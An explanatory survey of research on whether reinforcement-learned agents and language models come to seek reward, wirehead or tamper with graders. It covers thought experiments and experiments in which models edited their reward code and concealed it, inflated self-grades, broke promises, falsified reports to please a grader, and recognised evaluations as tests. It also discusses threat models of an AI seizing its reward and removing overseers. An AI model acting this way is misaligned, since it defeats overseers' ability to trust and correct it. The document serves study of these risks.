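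A clever robot could also foresee that pressing the button would strengthen its habit of pressing until it stopped collecting rubbish, and so would leave the button alone. This is Omohundro's argument that a system will protect its goals, plus the claim that training has given the system a goal other than reward. Turner thinks the same reasoning explains why people usually don't wirehead. They have learned to care about things such as dogs, and they can foresee that wireheading would make them stop caring.

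Turner concludes that reward won't be a trained agent's main goal, though he expects it to be a secondary one. He sets AIXI aside because it seeks reward by definition, and he knows of no real training method that tends towards AIXI. In 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which use rewards to directly adjust how an agent tends to act, without building a model of the world.

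One objection is that training keeps whatever earns high reward, so it should produce agents that seek reward. Turner answers that evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet few people make that their goal. Selection also can't favor one goal over others that are always achieved at the same time. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a certain object, and that object is the only red thing around, then training selects equally for seeking reward, seeking the object and seeking red things.

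Textbook proofs that certain algorithms end up with the policy that earns the most reward assume that the agent tries everything, or that the algorithm already knows what every action would bring. A real robot that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. Turner points out that if the proofs applied to people, someone who had never tried cocaine would have to cross the world to get some, because the high reward at the end would raise the value of every step leading to it.

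Critics on LessWrong found a weakness in the comparison with blue walls. A blue wall stops predicting reward as soon as the robot moves to another room, but reward always predicts itself. Graders also make mistakes, so reward doesn't always match finished work. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 jobs are too hard for the agent, but that it could fool the grader with a fake on each of them. An agent that aims to finish the work is rewarded for 950 jobs, and one that aims for the grader's approval is rewarded for all 1,000. Training therefore favours the second agent whenever it includes jobs on which the two behave differently. Turner's argument is strongest when reward tracks the task almost perfectly, at least until the agent has settled on the task as its goal.

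### A button that pays ten

The cleaning robot's update rule shows how much depends on an agent's experience. Suppose a learner can do a task for a reward of 1 or press a button for a reward of 10. Its estimates for both start at 0, and like the robot, it corrects an estimate by a tenth of the error after each try.

If the learner never presses the button, its estimate for the task climbs to 0.65 after ten tries and 0.995 after fifty, while its estimate for the button stays at 0. Pressing the button would give ten times as much reward, but the rule can't take that into account. A learner that always picks the option with the higher estimate will do the task indefinitely.

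Now suppose the agent bumps into the button after fifty tasks. Its estimate for the button jumps to 1, just above its estimate of 0.995 for the task, so it presses again. After ten presses, its estimate for the button has reached 6.5. One accident was enough to make this agent give up the task. A slower learner, which corrected its estimates by a twentieth of the error, would need three accidents once its estimate for the task had settled near 1.

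Whether the accident happens depends on how the learner explores and where the button is. If the learner acts at random on 1% of its turns, and half of its random actions press the button, it has a 99.3% chance of pressing it at least once in 1,000 turns. If reaching the button instead takes five random actions in a row, each with the same 0.5% chance of happening on a given turn, the chance of success on any one attempt is about three in a trillion.

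In their simplest form, the policy gradient methods that Turner had in mind make an action more likely after it earns a reward, and its alternatives less likely, without needing a table of estimates. A learner that starts with a 1% chance of pressing the button becomes slightly less likely to press it each time the task earns a reward. Averaged over very many runs, the updates make pressing the button more likely, because the rare presses earn a much larger reward. But in over a third of 100-turn runs, the learner never presses the button, and in all of those runs training makes it less likely to do so.

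A learner that can foresee results and plan can decide whether to press the button without first pressing it by accident. If it scores the future by predicted reward, a hundred presses score 1,000 and a hundred tasks score 100, so it goes to the button at once, as Ring and Orseau's agent would. If earlier rewards have taught it to value finished tasks, a hundred presses score 0, and it won't try even one because it can foresee that a single press would be enough to hook it. Turner describes this second planner, which behaves like Yudkowsky refusing Stock's pill.

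The difficult case is an agent with both kinds of value. Suppose it values each finished task at 1 and each unit of reward at w. A turn of work is then worth 1 + w, and a press is worth 10w, so it will press if

10w > 1 + w

or in other words if w is more than one-ninth. An agent could care eight times as much about a finished task as about a unit of reward and still choose the button. If the button paid 1,000, a value of w just over 1/999 would do. So even if Turner is right that reward will be a secondary motive, the agent may wirehead when the available reward is large enough. It would be safer if extra reward counted for less and less as it accumulated, which this sum ignores.

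### Learners built like brains

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to predict how future AI might behave, had already made part of Turner's point, but about a different kind of agent. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (Byrnes, 2021) describes an agent that learns a model of the world, learns which things in the model tend to bring reward, and plans to get them. It can't look up a plan's reward in advance, so it has to judge the plan from experience.

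Byrnes pictures an agent with desires and a simple-minded demon that edits them. Whenever a reward differs from what the agent expected, the demon changes how desirable the agent finds whatever it is thinking about. Sometimes the agent is thinking about the reward signal itself, so it may come to want that. It will also come to want food and friendship, because it was thinking about those at other times. Byrnes therefore distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, a desire for more reward if other things are equal, from a strong one, in which the agent cares about nothing else. He thinks almost everyone has the weak drive and almost nobody has the strong one.

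He gives two main reasons why ordinary things get most of the credit. First, if credit goes to whatever comes slightly before a surprise, the reward signal itself arrives too late. Second, he describes an effect he calls "finders keepers". A child learns that eating candy brings a reward, and years later learns that a signal in her brain goes with it. By then the candy already predicts the whole reward, so there is no error left to correct, and she doesn't start to crave the signal. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals blocking.

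This protection fails in the button example. The learner predicts a reward of about 1 from its task, and the button gives a reward of 10. The prediction error is large, and the button is the most obvious thing to credit for it.

In *Reward button alignment* (2025), Byrnes considered controlling a brain-like AI by pressing a button connected to its reward function whenever it did as it was told. He thinks the AI would come to want the button pressed, but only after a few "hits". Telling it about the button wouldn't be enough, just as people don't get hooked on drugs by hearing that they exist. The AI would also have to see each press, so that it had something definite to want. It wouldn't need millions of repetitions, just as a person who has eaten one delicious meal can plan a return to the restaurant, including the reservation and the bus route.

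Such an AI might do a lot of useful work until it could take the button, and then it would have a reason to get rid of anyone who could disconnect it. Byrnes calls the plan terrible. His view of the general approach seems not to have improved by July 2026, when he published an FAQ titled "RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI".

One reader objected that human addicts often want to stop wanting the drug, so a clever AI might treat its craving as foreign and remove it. Byrnes answered that addicts have second thoughts because they have other drives, and his plan calls for turning those off first. If he is right, a person's resistance to the electrode depends on having many other drives, and an AI designed with one overwhelming source of reward would lack that defence.

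### The policy and the algorithm

Leo Gao, another alignment researcher, agreed with Turner's headline claim but not with his optimism about wireheading. In *Towards deconfusing wireheading and reward maximization*, Gao (2022) separates the policy, which chooses actions, from the learning algorithm, which adjusts the policy after each reward. People tend to lump the two together as "the agent".

Gao argues that when the computer running the agent is part of the world the agent acts in, a policy can't care about "reward" as such, only about particular things in the world. One policy might want a large number in a certain memory register, another might want a different reward program, and a third might want a particular transistor to misfire. Each gets a perfect score while the learning algorithm is running, and a policy that tampered as a means to some other goal might too. So even if policies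 don't want reward, they could still wirehead. Gao's companion post, *clarifying wireheading terminology*, reserves the term for direct tampering with the signal that enters the learning algorithm, and gives drugs that act on dopamine receptors as a human example.

Policies that tamper get the highest reward of all possible policies, so a sufficiently powerful learning algorithm should tend to find them. In the button example, the highest-reward policy presses the button from the first turn. Gao thinks that whether training reaches such a policy depends on how powerful the algorithm is, how easily a policy can tamper, and which policies the algorithm is biased towards.

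He explains human refusal the same way. A person identifies with her policy, which he locates in the neocortex, and her policy can predict that an electrode would produce enormous reward. Her reward circuitry is less sophisticated and can't predict this. It responds only once the current is on, when it begins to rewire the rest of her brain to want more. Her policy can prevent this by keeping the electrode out of reach. Addiction happens when the policy fails to foresee the consequences.

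On this view, people refuse because their planning is more sophisticated than the algorithm that trains them. A stronger training algorithm might overcome that refusal. But one reply to Gao pointed out that an algorithm strengthens policies that short-circuit their reward only "if they are instantiated", so something like those policies must first occur during training. The learner that never presses the button doesn't meet this condition. A powerful algorithm could try more policies, or use a model to predict their results, but one that only tested the same few habits faster would be no more likely to discover the button.

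Turner and the writer gwern also disagree about which algorithms make reward the optimization target. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* (2024), a question posted on LessWrong, credits gwern with the view that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments that would settle how broad. The usual example is game-playing programs that search ahead for the most rewarding move. Turner limits his claim to policy gradients, which partly concedes gwern's point. How much this matters depends on how much planning future systems do.

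### Cohen's six assumptions

A more direct challenge to Turner came from *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022), which considers an idealised agent that learns its goal from what it observes. People might send the agent a large reward to show that they are satisfied with something in the world. The agent may conclude that what satisfied them was sending the reward, and the paper argues that "no observation can refute that".

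Michael Cohen explains the argument with a magic box that displays a number from 0 to 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. Two theories fit the agent's experience so far equally well. The distal theory is that the reward is the number on the box, and the proximal theory is that it is the number the camera sees. An agent could test them by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the lens. It would receive a reward of 1, whatever the box displayed, and drop the distal theory.

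In an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, he sets out six assumptions behind the conclusion that a sufficiently advanced agent would run such a test and then take control of its reward:

- The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
- It plans rationally when it is uncertain, and understands the value of information.
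- It doesn't start with an overwhelming bias towards the distal theory.
- Experiments cost it little.
- Some course of action open to it would give it lasting control of its reward.
- It can probably beat a less capable opponent at any game it is possible to win.

The argument depends heavily on the third and fourth assumptions. Suppose honest work earns a reward of 0.6 a day, control of the camera would earn 1, and a test takes up one day of work. If the agent gives the proximal theory a 10% chance, the test would gain an expected 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 for each remaining day, so it is worth doing if more than 15 days remain. If the agent gives the theory a one-in-a-billion chance, the test is worth doing only if more than 1.5 billion days remain. Cohen thinks a chess program is like the second agent, because "I get reward for winning" is far simpler than any theory about computers on planet Earth.

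The last two assumptions concern what happens next. Like Bengio and colleagues, Cohen expects a capable agent to protect its reward from interference. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* lists asteroids and cosmic rays among the threats the agent might guard against. Since more energy could always reduce the risk slightly, the agent would compete with people for all the available energy.

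Cohen doesn't claim that every possible agent meets these conditions. He designed an agent that violates the second because it assumes the worst, within reason, about anything new. An agent that cares only about the next hour violates the fourth, because an experiment would use up much of that hour.

Cohen also answered Turner that an agent able to succeed at a new video game has to treat something on the screen, such as the score, as evidence of what it should be trying to do. The agent can then interfere with that evidence, whether or not anyone calls the score a reward. Turner would say that a program simply wants to win at chess, while Cohen would say that it firmly believes reward comes from winning, but Cohen thinks these describe the same thing. His description draws attention to the strong bias that keeps the program from considering other theories of where reward comes from.

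This is a good reply for an agent that must keep learning its goal from feedback while it works. It is weaker for an agent whose rewards stop when training ends, because that agent may just keep doing what it has learned. Cohen grants that such agents exist but expects them to be of limited use in some settings. He also asks whether an agent could get far more reward than any person without trying to. His chess example suggests it could, as long as the task stays narrow.

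Cohen thinks the comparison with evolution shows little, because evolution is slow. Sperm banks haven't existed for long enough to shape human desires. A training algorithm with a model of the world could simulate a world with sperm banks, identify which policies did well in it, and correct the others before the situation arose.

### How far people resemble trained agents

Turner's more important comparison is with a single human life, in which a person's own reward circuitry trains her, yet she still turns down the electrode. But some people strongly value reward, and Turner regards them as the best remaining evidence against his view. In a footnote, he also guesses that most people who weren't very hungry would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. By his own definition, they would be acting as reward optimizers, at least about pizza. He adds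 that he doesn't know how pleasure relates to the brain's reward signal, and Berridge's experiments give good reason to distinguish the two. Still, these cases favour the prediction that trained agents will want reward to some degree, which can be enough in the button example.

Most people who refuse have also never felt the current. They might be like the planner, which foresees what a press would do to its values, or like the simple learner, whose estimate for the button is still 0. Both leave the button alone, but the simple learner is hooked after one press. Turner would keep the button away from an AI until it can foresee the effects of pressing it, just as parents should keep cocaine away from children who are too young to understand addiction. People can often do this with drugs, but it is harder in training, because an agent explores by design and its reward may come from a file or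 a human reader that it has to deal with constantly. People's refusals are therefore evidence mainly that agents will refuse if they develop other goals before they can reach the reward.

Evolution is also part of the reason people refuse. Tomasik, who pointed out that natural selection works against addicts, asks in *how likely is wireheading* whether wireheading is uncommon only for this reason or would also be rare among newly created agents, and doesn't claim to know. If selection is the main reason, people refuse partly because their ancestors did, and a new kind of agent wouldn't have inherited that tendency. Developers discard models that behave badly, but they can only select against tampering they notice.

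The reward itself also differs between animals and machines. In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield ask how biological systems get a reward function and why the value of the same thing changes with context. They discuss theories in which animals track the difference between their present internal state and a desired one. An animal that works like this has less to gain from food once it is full. A designer's reward function can give a machine the same reward for the thousandth press as for the first, so the machine has more to gain from wireheading.

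Some of what people care about may not come from reward learning. One of Turner's critics doubted that the fear of death, or the wish for one's children to succeed, looks like the product of training on a reward signal. If such desires are what make people refuse the electrode, their refusal is weak evidence about an agent that got all its goals from reward.

A designer who grades an agent's answers can inspect a suspicious success and withhold the reward, which evolution could not do. Careful grading therefore favours agents that refuse to wirehead. Careless grading has the opposite effect, because an agent that thinks about what the grader will accept then gets more reward than one that thinks about the task. A brain's reward circuitry can also be fooled, by saccharin for instance, but a person gains little from forming theories about how it works.

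More training episodes mostly make wireheading more likely. Suppose an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of stumbling on the button in each episode. A person who goes through 10,000 comparable episodes has a 1% chance of finding it. A model that goes through 10 million will find it about ten times on average, and has less than one chance in 10,000 of never finding it. More episodes also strengthen the habits of doing the task, but one large reward can quickly overtake them, as the button example shows. These figures would matter less for a brain-like AI if Byrnes is right that it could learn from a handful of tries.

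### Agents that have read about reward

Turner's essay assumed that an agent learns about the world during reinforcement learning, much as a child does. People acquire friends and interests long before they learn that the brain has a reward system. Language models, by contrast, first learn to predict text, including text about reinforcement learning and machines that seek reward, and only then start to receive rewards. Turner noted in 2022 that he hadn't analysed this case.

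In December 2025 he withdrew the argument that an agent in early training couldn't be thinking about reward. A language model can think about reward, and if it does so just before receiving one, training may strengthen the thought. He also worried that a model might learn the stereotype that clever AIs always seek reward and then act on it. A commenter on Gao's terminology post had made a related guess that a planner whose values came from GPT-3, an early language model, would probably give a high rating to a plan such as typing a command that would make it feel "really really really amazingly good".

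This is probably the most important difference between people and current systems, and it makes reward-seeking more likely. But the same text is full of people who care about their work and one another, and a model may take on some of their values before it receives any reward. Those values could then compete with a desire for reward, as an addict's other desires do when she wants to stop.

Olli Järviniemi, who had praised Turner's essay in a review, also revised his view. He retracted the review and later reinstated it with a clarification. He still thinks it isn't true by definition that trained agents care about reward, but he now considers various forms of reward-seeking very likely and is unsure how strategic they will become. Turner reports arguing with Yoshua Bengio after a talk in which, as Turner understood it, Bengio said that reinforcement learning produces reward maximisers by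 default. One reader suggested that Bengio meant the aim of the training algorithm and Turner the aim of the trained policy, the distinction Gao had drawn. Turner didn't think this explained the slides from the talk.

Turner still predicts that nobody will produce a reward optimizer by accident. To prove him wrong, someone would have to publish a result in which a trained system, across varied tasks, chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward more than 70% of the time. The system would have to learn this from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions or demonstrations that told it to maximise reward. It would also have to interfere with the reward signal itself, not just find an unintended way to complete the task. A second prediction has a stricter test, which also requires evidence that the model wasn't just imitating what it had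 read about badly behaved AIs, such as the same behaviour in a model that had never read about AI. Such a model would be a closer match for the people in Turner's comparison, who formed most of their values before they knew that reward circuitry existed.

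## What trained agents do when they can alter their reward

Before anyone tested what trained agents do when they can alter their reward, *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) presented simplified versions of AIXI and related agents that run in a web browser. In one demonstration, an agent designed to maximise reward, like Ring and Orseau's, searches a maze for a tile that dispenses reward. Another tile changes the agent's sensors so that every later reward reads as about 10¹⁶, roughly the largest whole number the programming language handles reliably.

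The agent plans six steps ahead, so it looks for the dispenser as usual until the other tile is within six steps, then heads straight to that tile. After that it does nothing useful, because every action brings the same enormous reward. This is reward tampering, since the tile changes the signal the agent receives. But the demonstration shows little about training, because Aslanides gave the agent both the aim of maximising reward and a way to search for plans that achieve it. The behaviour also depends heavily on how far ahead the agent plans, since a tile seven steps away has no effect on what it does.

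Aslanides also tested agents that seek knowledge instead of reward, and confirmed Hibbard's worry about static. Two agents that scored observations by how surprising they were stayed beside a source of random noise and stopped exploring. They hadn't tampered with anything, but surprise was a bad measure of learning. A third agent scored observations by how much they changed its beliefs about the maze, and it explored normally.

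### Language models that can reach their own grade

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could game, from flattering a user's political views to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. They then put the model in a new environment where it could read and edit the program that computed its reward. It edited the program to raise its reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts, and tried to hide the change in seven of those. A model trained only to be helpful made no such edits in 100,000 attempts.

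These edits count as reward tampering even under the narrowest definition. The training had rewarded smaller kinds of cheating but never this one, so the model had generalised from them. Still, it tampered only about once in 730 attempts, and some of the edits look more like confusion than planning. In one, the model was searching for a record of how many training episodes it had completed when it came across the reward program.

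The other 32,723 attempts don't show that the model declined the reward, because it may never have considered editing its reward program. A model that never considers this is more like the learner that has never pressed the button than like Yudkowsky turning down Stock's pill.

Africa and Ting trained two fairly small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds to do single-digit sums, judge whether film reviews were positive, and summarise news articles in a sentence. In one condition, the model answered a question and then graded its own answer from 0 to 1. This grade was the reward, so the model had an obvious way to increase its reward. In a second condition, the model still graded itself, but an external score determined the reward. In a third, the model gave no grades and trained on the external score.

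The effect was largest for summaries. When Llama's own grade set its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the external score of its summaries stayed at about 0.05. When the external score set the reward, the summaries scored about 0.20. The models' grades exceeded the external scores by about 0.92 when the grades set the reward, and by about 0.55 when they didn't. So the grades were already much too high, and linking them to reward added about 0.37. Some of the 0.55 may come from how the external score works, since it measured how far a summary's wording overlapped with a reference summary, and a decent summary can use different wording.

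The excess was only about 0.20 on film reviews, and close to zero or negative when the grades didn't affect the reward. Mistral inflated its grades for arithmetic but still got about 75% of the sums right, so a model can exploit its reward without abandoning the task.

Africa and Ting also proved that an ideal agent would always inflate its grade under these rules. If honest work earns at most r on average, and the agent can always give itself 1, then each step of honest work earns at least 1 − r less than inflating the grade. Unlike an ideal agent, the models in the experiment learned by a policy gradient method, so training could reinforce high grades only after the models had tried them. They wrote a grade every time, so they were bound to try high ones early.

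Africa and Ting call this wireheading, and it fits Armstrong's definition because the grades stopped measuring the quality of the work. But the models didn't alter the reward process. The program turned grades into rewards as designed, and the designers' mistake was to trust the grades, so the behavior is closer to what Everitt calls reward gaming. The result shows that training will reinforce an easy route to reward once a model has found it, but not that the models wanted reward, since a simple habit of writing "1" would produce the same numbers.

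### A reward with a ceiling

A model that grades itself can collect the full reward indefinitely. A machine whose reward worked like hunger might have less incentive to tamper. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested this with agents in small grid worlds. In one, DoorKey, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps.

The agent received a reward for reaching the goal, and a second, homeostatic reward for keeping its needs low. It had three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need began at 0.5 and grew a little with every step, and the matching event reduced it. The agent's total drive was

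D = (need to explore)² + (need to grasp)² + (need to open)²

At each step the agent received a reward equal to the fall in D, or a penalty equal to the rise. Over a whole episode these amounts add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … = D₀ − D at the end

D starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 and can't go below zero, so the agent can never collect more than 0.75 in total reward from relieving its needs, however often it does so.

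Metoyer then added an action that reset all three needs to zero. Using it on the first step earns the whole 0.75. If each need then grows by 1/160 a step and nothing else relieves it, it reaches 0.1 after 16 steps, making D equal to 0.03. A second reset would earn 0.03, which only recovers what the agent lost while its needs were growing.

Reaching the goal quickly gave a reward of nearly 1, so an agent that maximised its total reward would reset its needs once or twice and go to the goal. Metoyer checked 200 DoorKey layouts and found that this plan always earned at least 1.46, while an agent that never reached the goal could earn at most 0.75.

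The trained agents mostly failed to find this plan. They learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy gradient method. They learned to reach the goal in 71 of 80 training runs without the reset action, but in 2 of 80 with it. Metoyer repeated the comparison in a second grid world, where the agent had to unlock a door and pick up a ball. Agents learned this task in 20 of 20 runs without the reset action and 0 of 20 with it.

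The DoorKey agents behaved almost at random, so it would be misleading to describe them as addicts. They reset their needs on between 6% and 27% of steps, depending on the settings, while an agent choosing randomly among its seven actions would do so on 14%. They still collected 93–96% of the reward they could get from their needs. They picked up the key in most episodes but seldom opened the door, and their total reward was less than half of what the best plan would have given them.

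All but one of the 80 runs reached the goal at least once, typically very early in training. Metoyer suggests that the agents didn't learn from this because random behaviour already earned nearly all of the 0.75. The frequent small rewards for relieving needs may have obscured the rare reward for reaching the goal. Metoyer didn't test this explanation, though the timing fits. Of the 77 runs that reached the goal and later failed, only seven had partly learned the task before losing it.

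By Everitt's classification, these agents tampered with their reward, because the reset falsified the needs that the reward function took as input. The result doesn't fit either prediction well. An agent that sought reward would also have gone to the goal, and one that declined it would not have used the reset. Turner's claim that reward shapes an agent without becoming its aim fits better, but the task didn't become their aim either.

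Metoyer also charged the agent for each reset in one of the DoorKey settings:

| Cost of a reset | Runs that learned the task | Median share of steps spent resetting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |
| No reset available | 20 of 20 | |

Before running the experiment, Metoyer predicted that only about three runs in 20 would learn the task with a tampering penalty of 0.1, but every run did. This is encouraging, but a designer can penalize tampering only after identifying the action that does it, and could often just remove that action instead.

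The needs did help when the agent couldn't reset them. Agents learned DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs when they were rewarded only for the goal, and in all 20 when Metoyer added the needs. But some agents still gamed their reward without altering it. When the needs grew faster, many agents repeatedly picked up the key and dropped it, because each pick-up relieved the need to grasp. At a growth rate of 1/30 a step, 18 of 20 runs ended this way. Metoyer found that similar agents, at a slightly faster growth rate, lost more reward from their other two needs than they gained from the key. In the second grid world, agents stopped doing this as they learned the task.

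These results come from one learning method in two small worlds where a reset was always within reach. Metoyer describes related results elsewhere. Hilda Osei (2026) trained an agent in a cleaning world. It got nearly the maximum reward from a cheap sensor but never achieved its real objective, much like the robot under the sofa. Ömer Veysel Çağatan and Xuandong Zhao (2026) put language models in text versions of well-known safety gridworlds. During reinforcement learning, the models became stuck in a strategy that earned fairly high reward before they had discovered a safer one.

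### Models that know about graders

Metoyer's agents had no concept of reward. A large language model's training data includes text about reinforcement learning, and the model may reason about its grader, the automated process that scores its answers during training. Such reasoning is hard to detect from behaviour. If the grader gives high scores to what the user wants, a model trying to help the user will do the same good work as one trying to satisfy the grader.

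Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed. The researchers work at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides. One copy learned that OpenAI's grader rewards single quotation marks in computer code while users prefer double ones. The other learned the reverse. Both kinds of quotation mark work equally well, so the model had no other strong reason to switch. They then compared how the copies wrote code:

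gap = rate of single quotes when the grader wants them − rate when users want them

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The documents had to describe a conflict between what the grader wanted and what someone else wanted because, in early trials, models that learned what one authority wanted tended to assume the others wanted it too.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, each to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom a model had been trained to please. It did worst with the model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to how that model was trained. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader.

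They then tested four stages from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model sided with the grader more strongly at the end of the run than at the beginning. Its preferences among users, OpenAI's leadership and European law, measured as a control, changed much less. The increase was clear on short programming problems and on a task about keeping promises, but uneven on two of the other main sets.

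In the promise task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then can't complete its work without it. This time the documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
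|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents, so the notable change is the fall to 9%. That fall means the model would usually keep its promise if it thought the grader wanted it to. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern in a second test, where the model could complete its task only by falsifying a report.

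A commenter on the LessWrong post *measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates* points out that company leaders don't usually have strong views on quotation marks, which may have weakened their side of the contest. This is a reasonable objection to the coding style tests, but it applies less to the honesty tests, since a company's leaders might well demand honesty. The late model followed the grader in those tests too.

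Models that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests were also more responsive to the grader than the original models. On one feature of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15.

These tests involved no actual reward, so no model altered one. The models changed their work to suit a grader they believed existed. This supports the prediction that trained agents seek reward, but in a weaker sense than Turner's definition, which requires a model to prefer getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without reward. The tests don't show that preference, because a model that breaks its promise still finishes the task.

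One of the study's examples comes closer to Turner's definition. A user asked for an odd number, but a note in the prompt revealed that the grader rewarded even ones, and the late o3 model gave an even number. The researchers chose this example to illustrate the behavior, so it doesn't show how often it happens. Across their targeted tests, the o3 models took actions aimed at the grader in about 40% of transcripts.

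Højmark and colleagues also collect evidence about more recent models. Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity during training and found signs that the model was thinking about a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found an internal representation of the grader, and the model earned less reward in training when researchers suppressed it. Thinking about the grader therefore probably helped the model earn reward. That possibility had led Turner to withdraw part of his argument in 2025.

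Cheating is a less reliable sign of a model's goals. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, recorded its highest rate of detected cheating by a public model when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model exploited the tests, but METR's result doesn't show that it altered the scoring. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a more recent report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That is good for their users, but a model that pursued a grader's approval would also stop cheating if it predicted that the grader would notice, so the improvement doesn't settle what these models' goals are.

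### Does more varied training make reward-seeking likelier?

The o3 result may not hold for other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes an attempt to repeat the study with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. This was a course project, and the two models' training differed in many ways, so it doesn't refute the original finding. But it is evidence that reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic checks doesn't always turn a language model into a reward-seeker.

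The amount and variety of training could explain the difference. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training will favour strategies that work everywhere, such as finding out what the grader rewards.

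A simple calculation shows why this might happen. Suppose a habit suited to one kind of task starts out 100 times as common as the habit of thinking about the grader, and each successful lesson makes both habits 1% more common. After 500 lessons on that kind of task, the ratio is still 100 to 1. Now suppose the 500 lessons are spread evenly over 20 kinds of task, each with its own habit. Each task's habit gets 25 lessons and becomes about 1.3 times as common as before. The habit of thinking about the grader gets all 500 and becomes about 145 times as common, which is enough to overtake the others.

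An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, gives a similar result. Enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant, however rare it is at the start, and the variety needed follows a power law. Neither calculation fully captures real training, in which a habit learned on one kind of task often helps with others. If the prediction is right, developers face a trade-off, because varied training also makes a model useful for many different jobs.

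### Asking models what they would choose

A researcher could put a version of Nozick's question to a model by offering it high reward without the task, or the task without the reward, and asking it to choose. Højmark and colleagues found that some models recognised questions of this kind as tests, which is a serious problem for relying on their stated choices. One model reasoned that it ought to side with users because graders would reward that answer. Another identified the grader's stated preference as a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership. GPT-5.5 also treated a choice between the grader and the user as a test, and wrote the code in the user's preferred style.

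A model might therefore decline reward because it expects to be rewarded for declining. This is why the researchers changed the models' beliefs through training instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt. People's answers about the experience machine are hard to interpret for other reasons, such as attachment to the lives they have, but probably few of Weijers's students expected a better mark for choosing reality. A language model was also trained on many people's explanations of why they would refuse, and it may repeat their answer without having the same reasons.

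A model that clearly works for the grader might value approval for its own sake, or it might seek approval to avoid being retrained. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a LessWrong post, argues that current models mostly want to please the grader and have no further motive. Some readers had found it reassuring that the late version of o3 might be "just" seeking reward within each episode, but a reply in the discussion under *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* cautioned that "we can't tell what it is".

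The measurements by Højmark and colleagues can't distinguish these motives either, because both lead a model to follow the grader as long as there is one. The motives would produce different behavior once the grading stopped. A model that wanted approval for its own sake would have nothing definite to aim at and might look for signs of a grader that isn't there, while one that had been pleasing its grader to avoid retraining could pursue whatever it had wanted all along.
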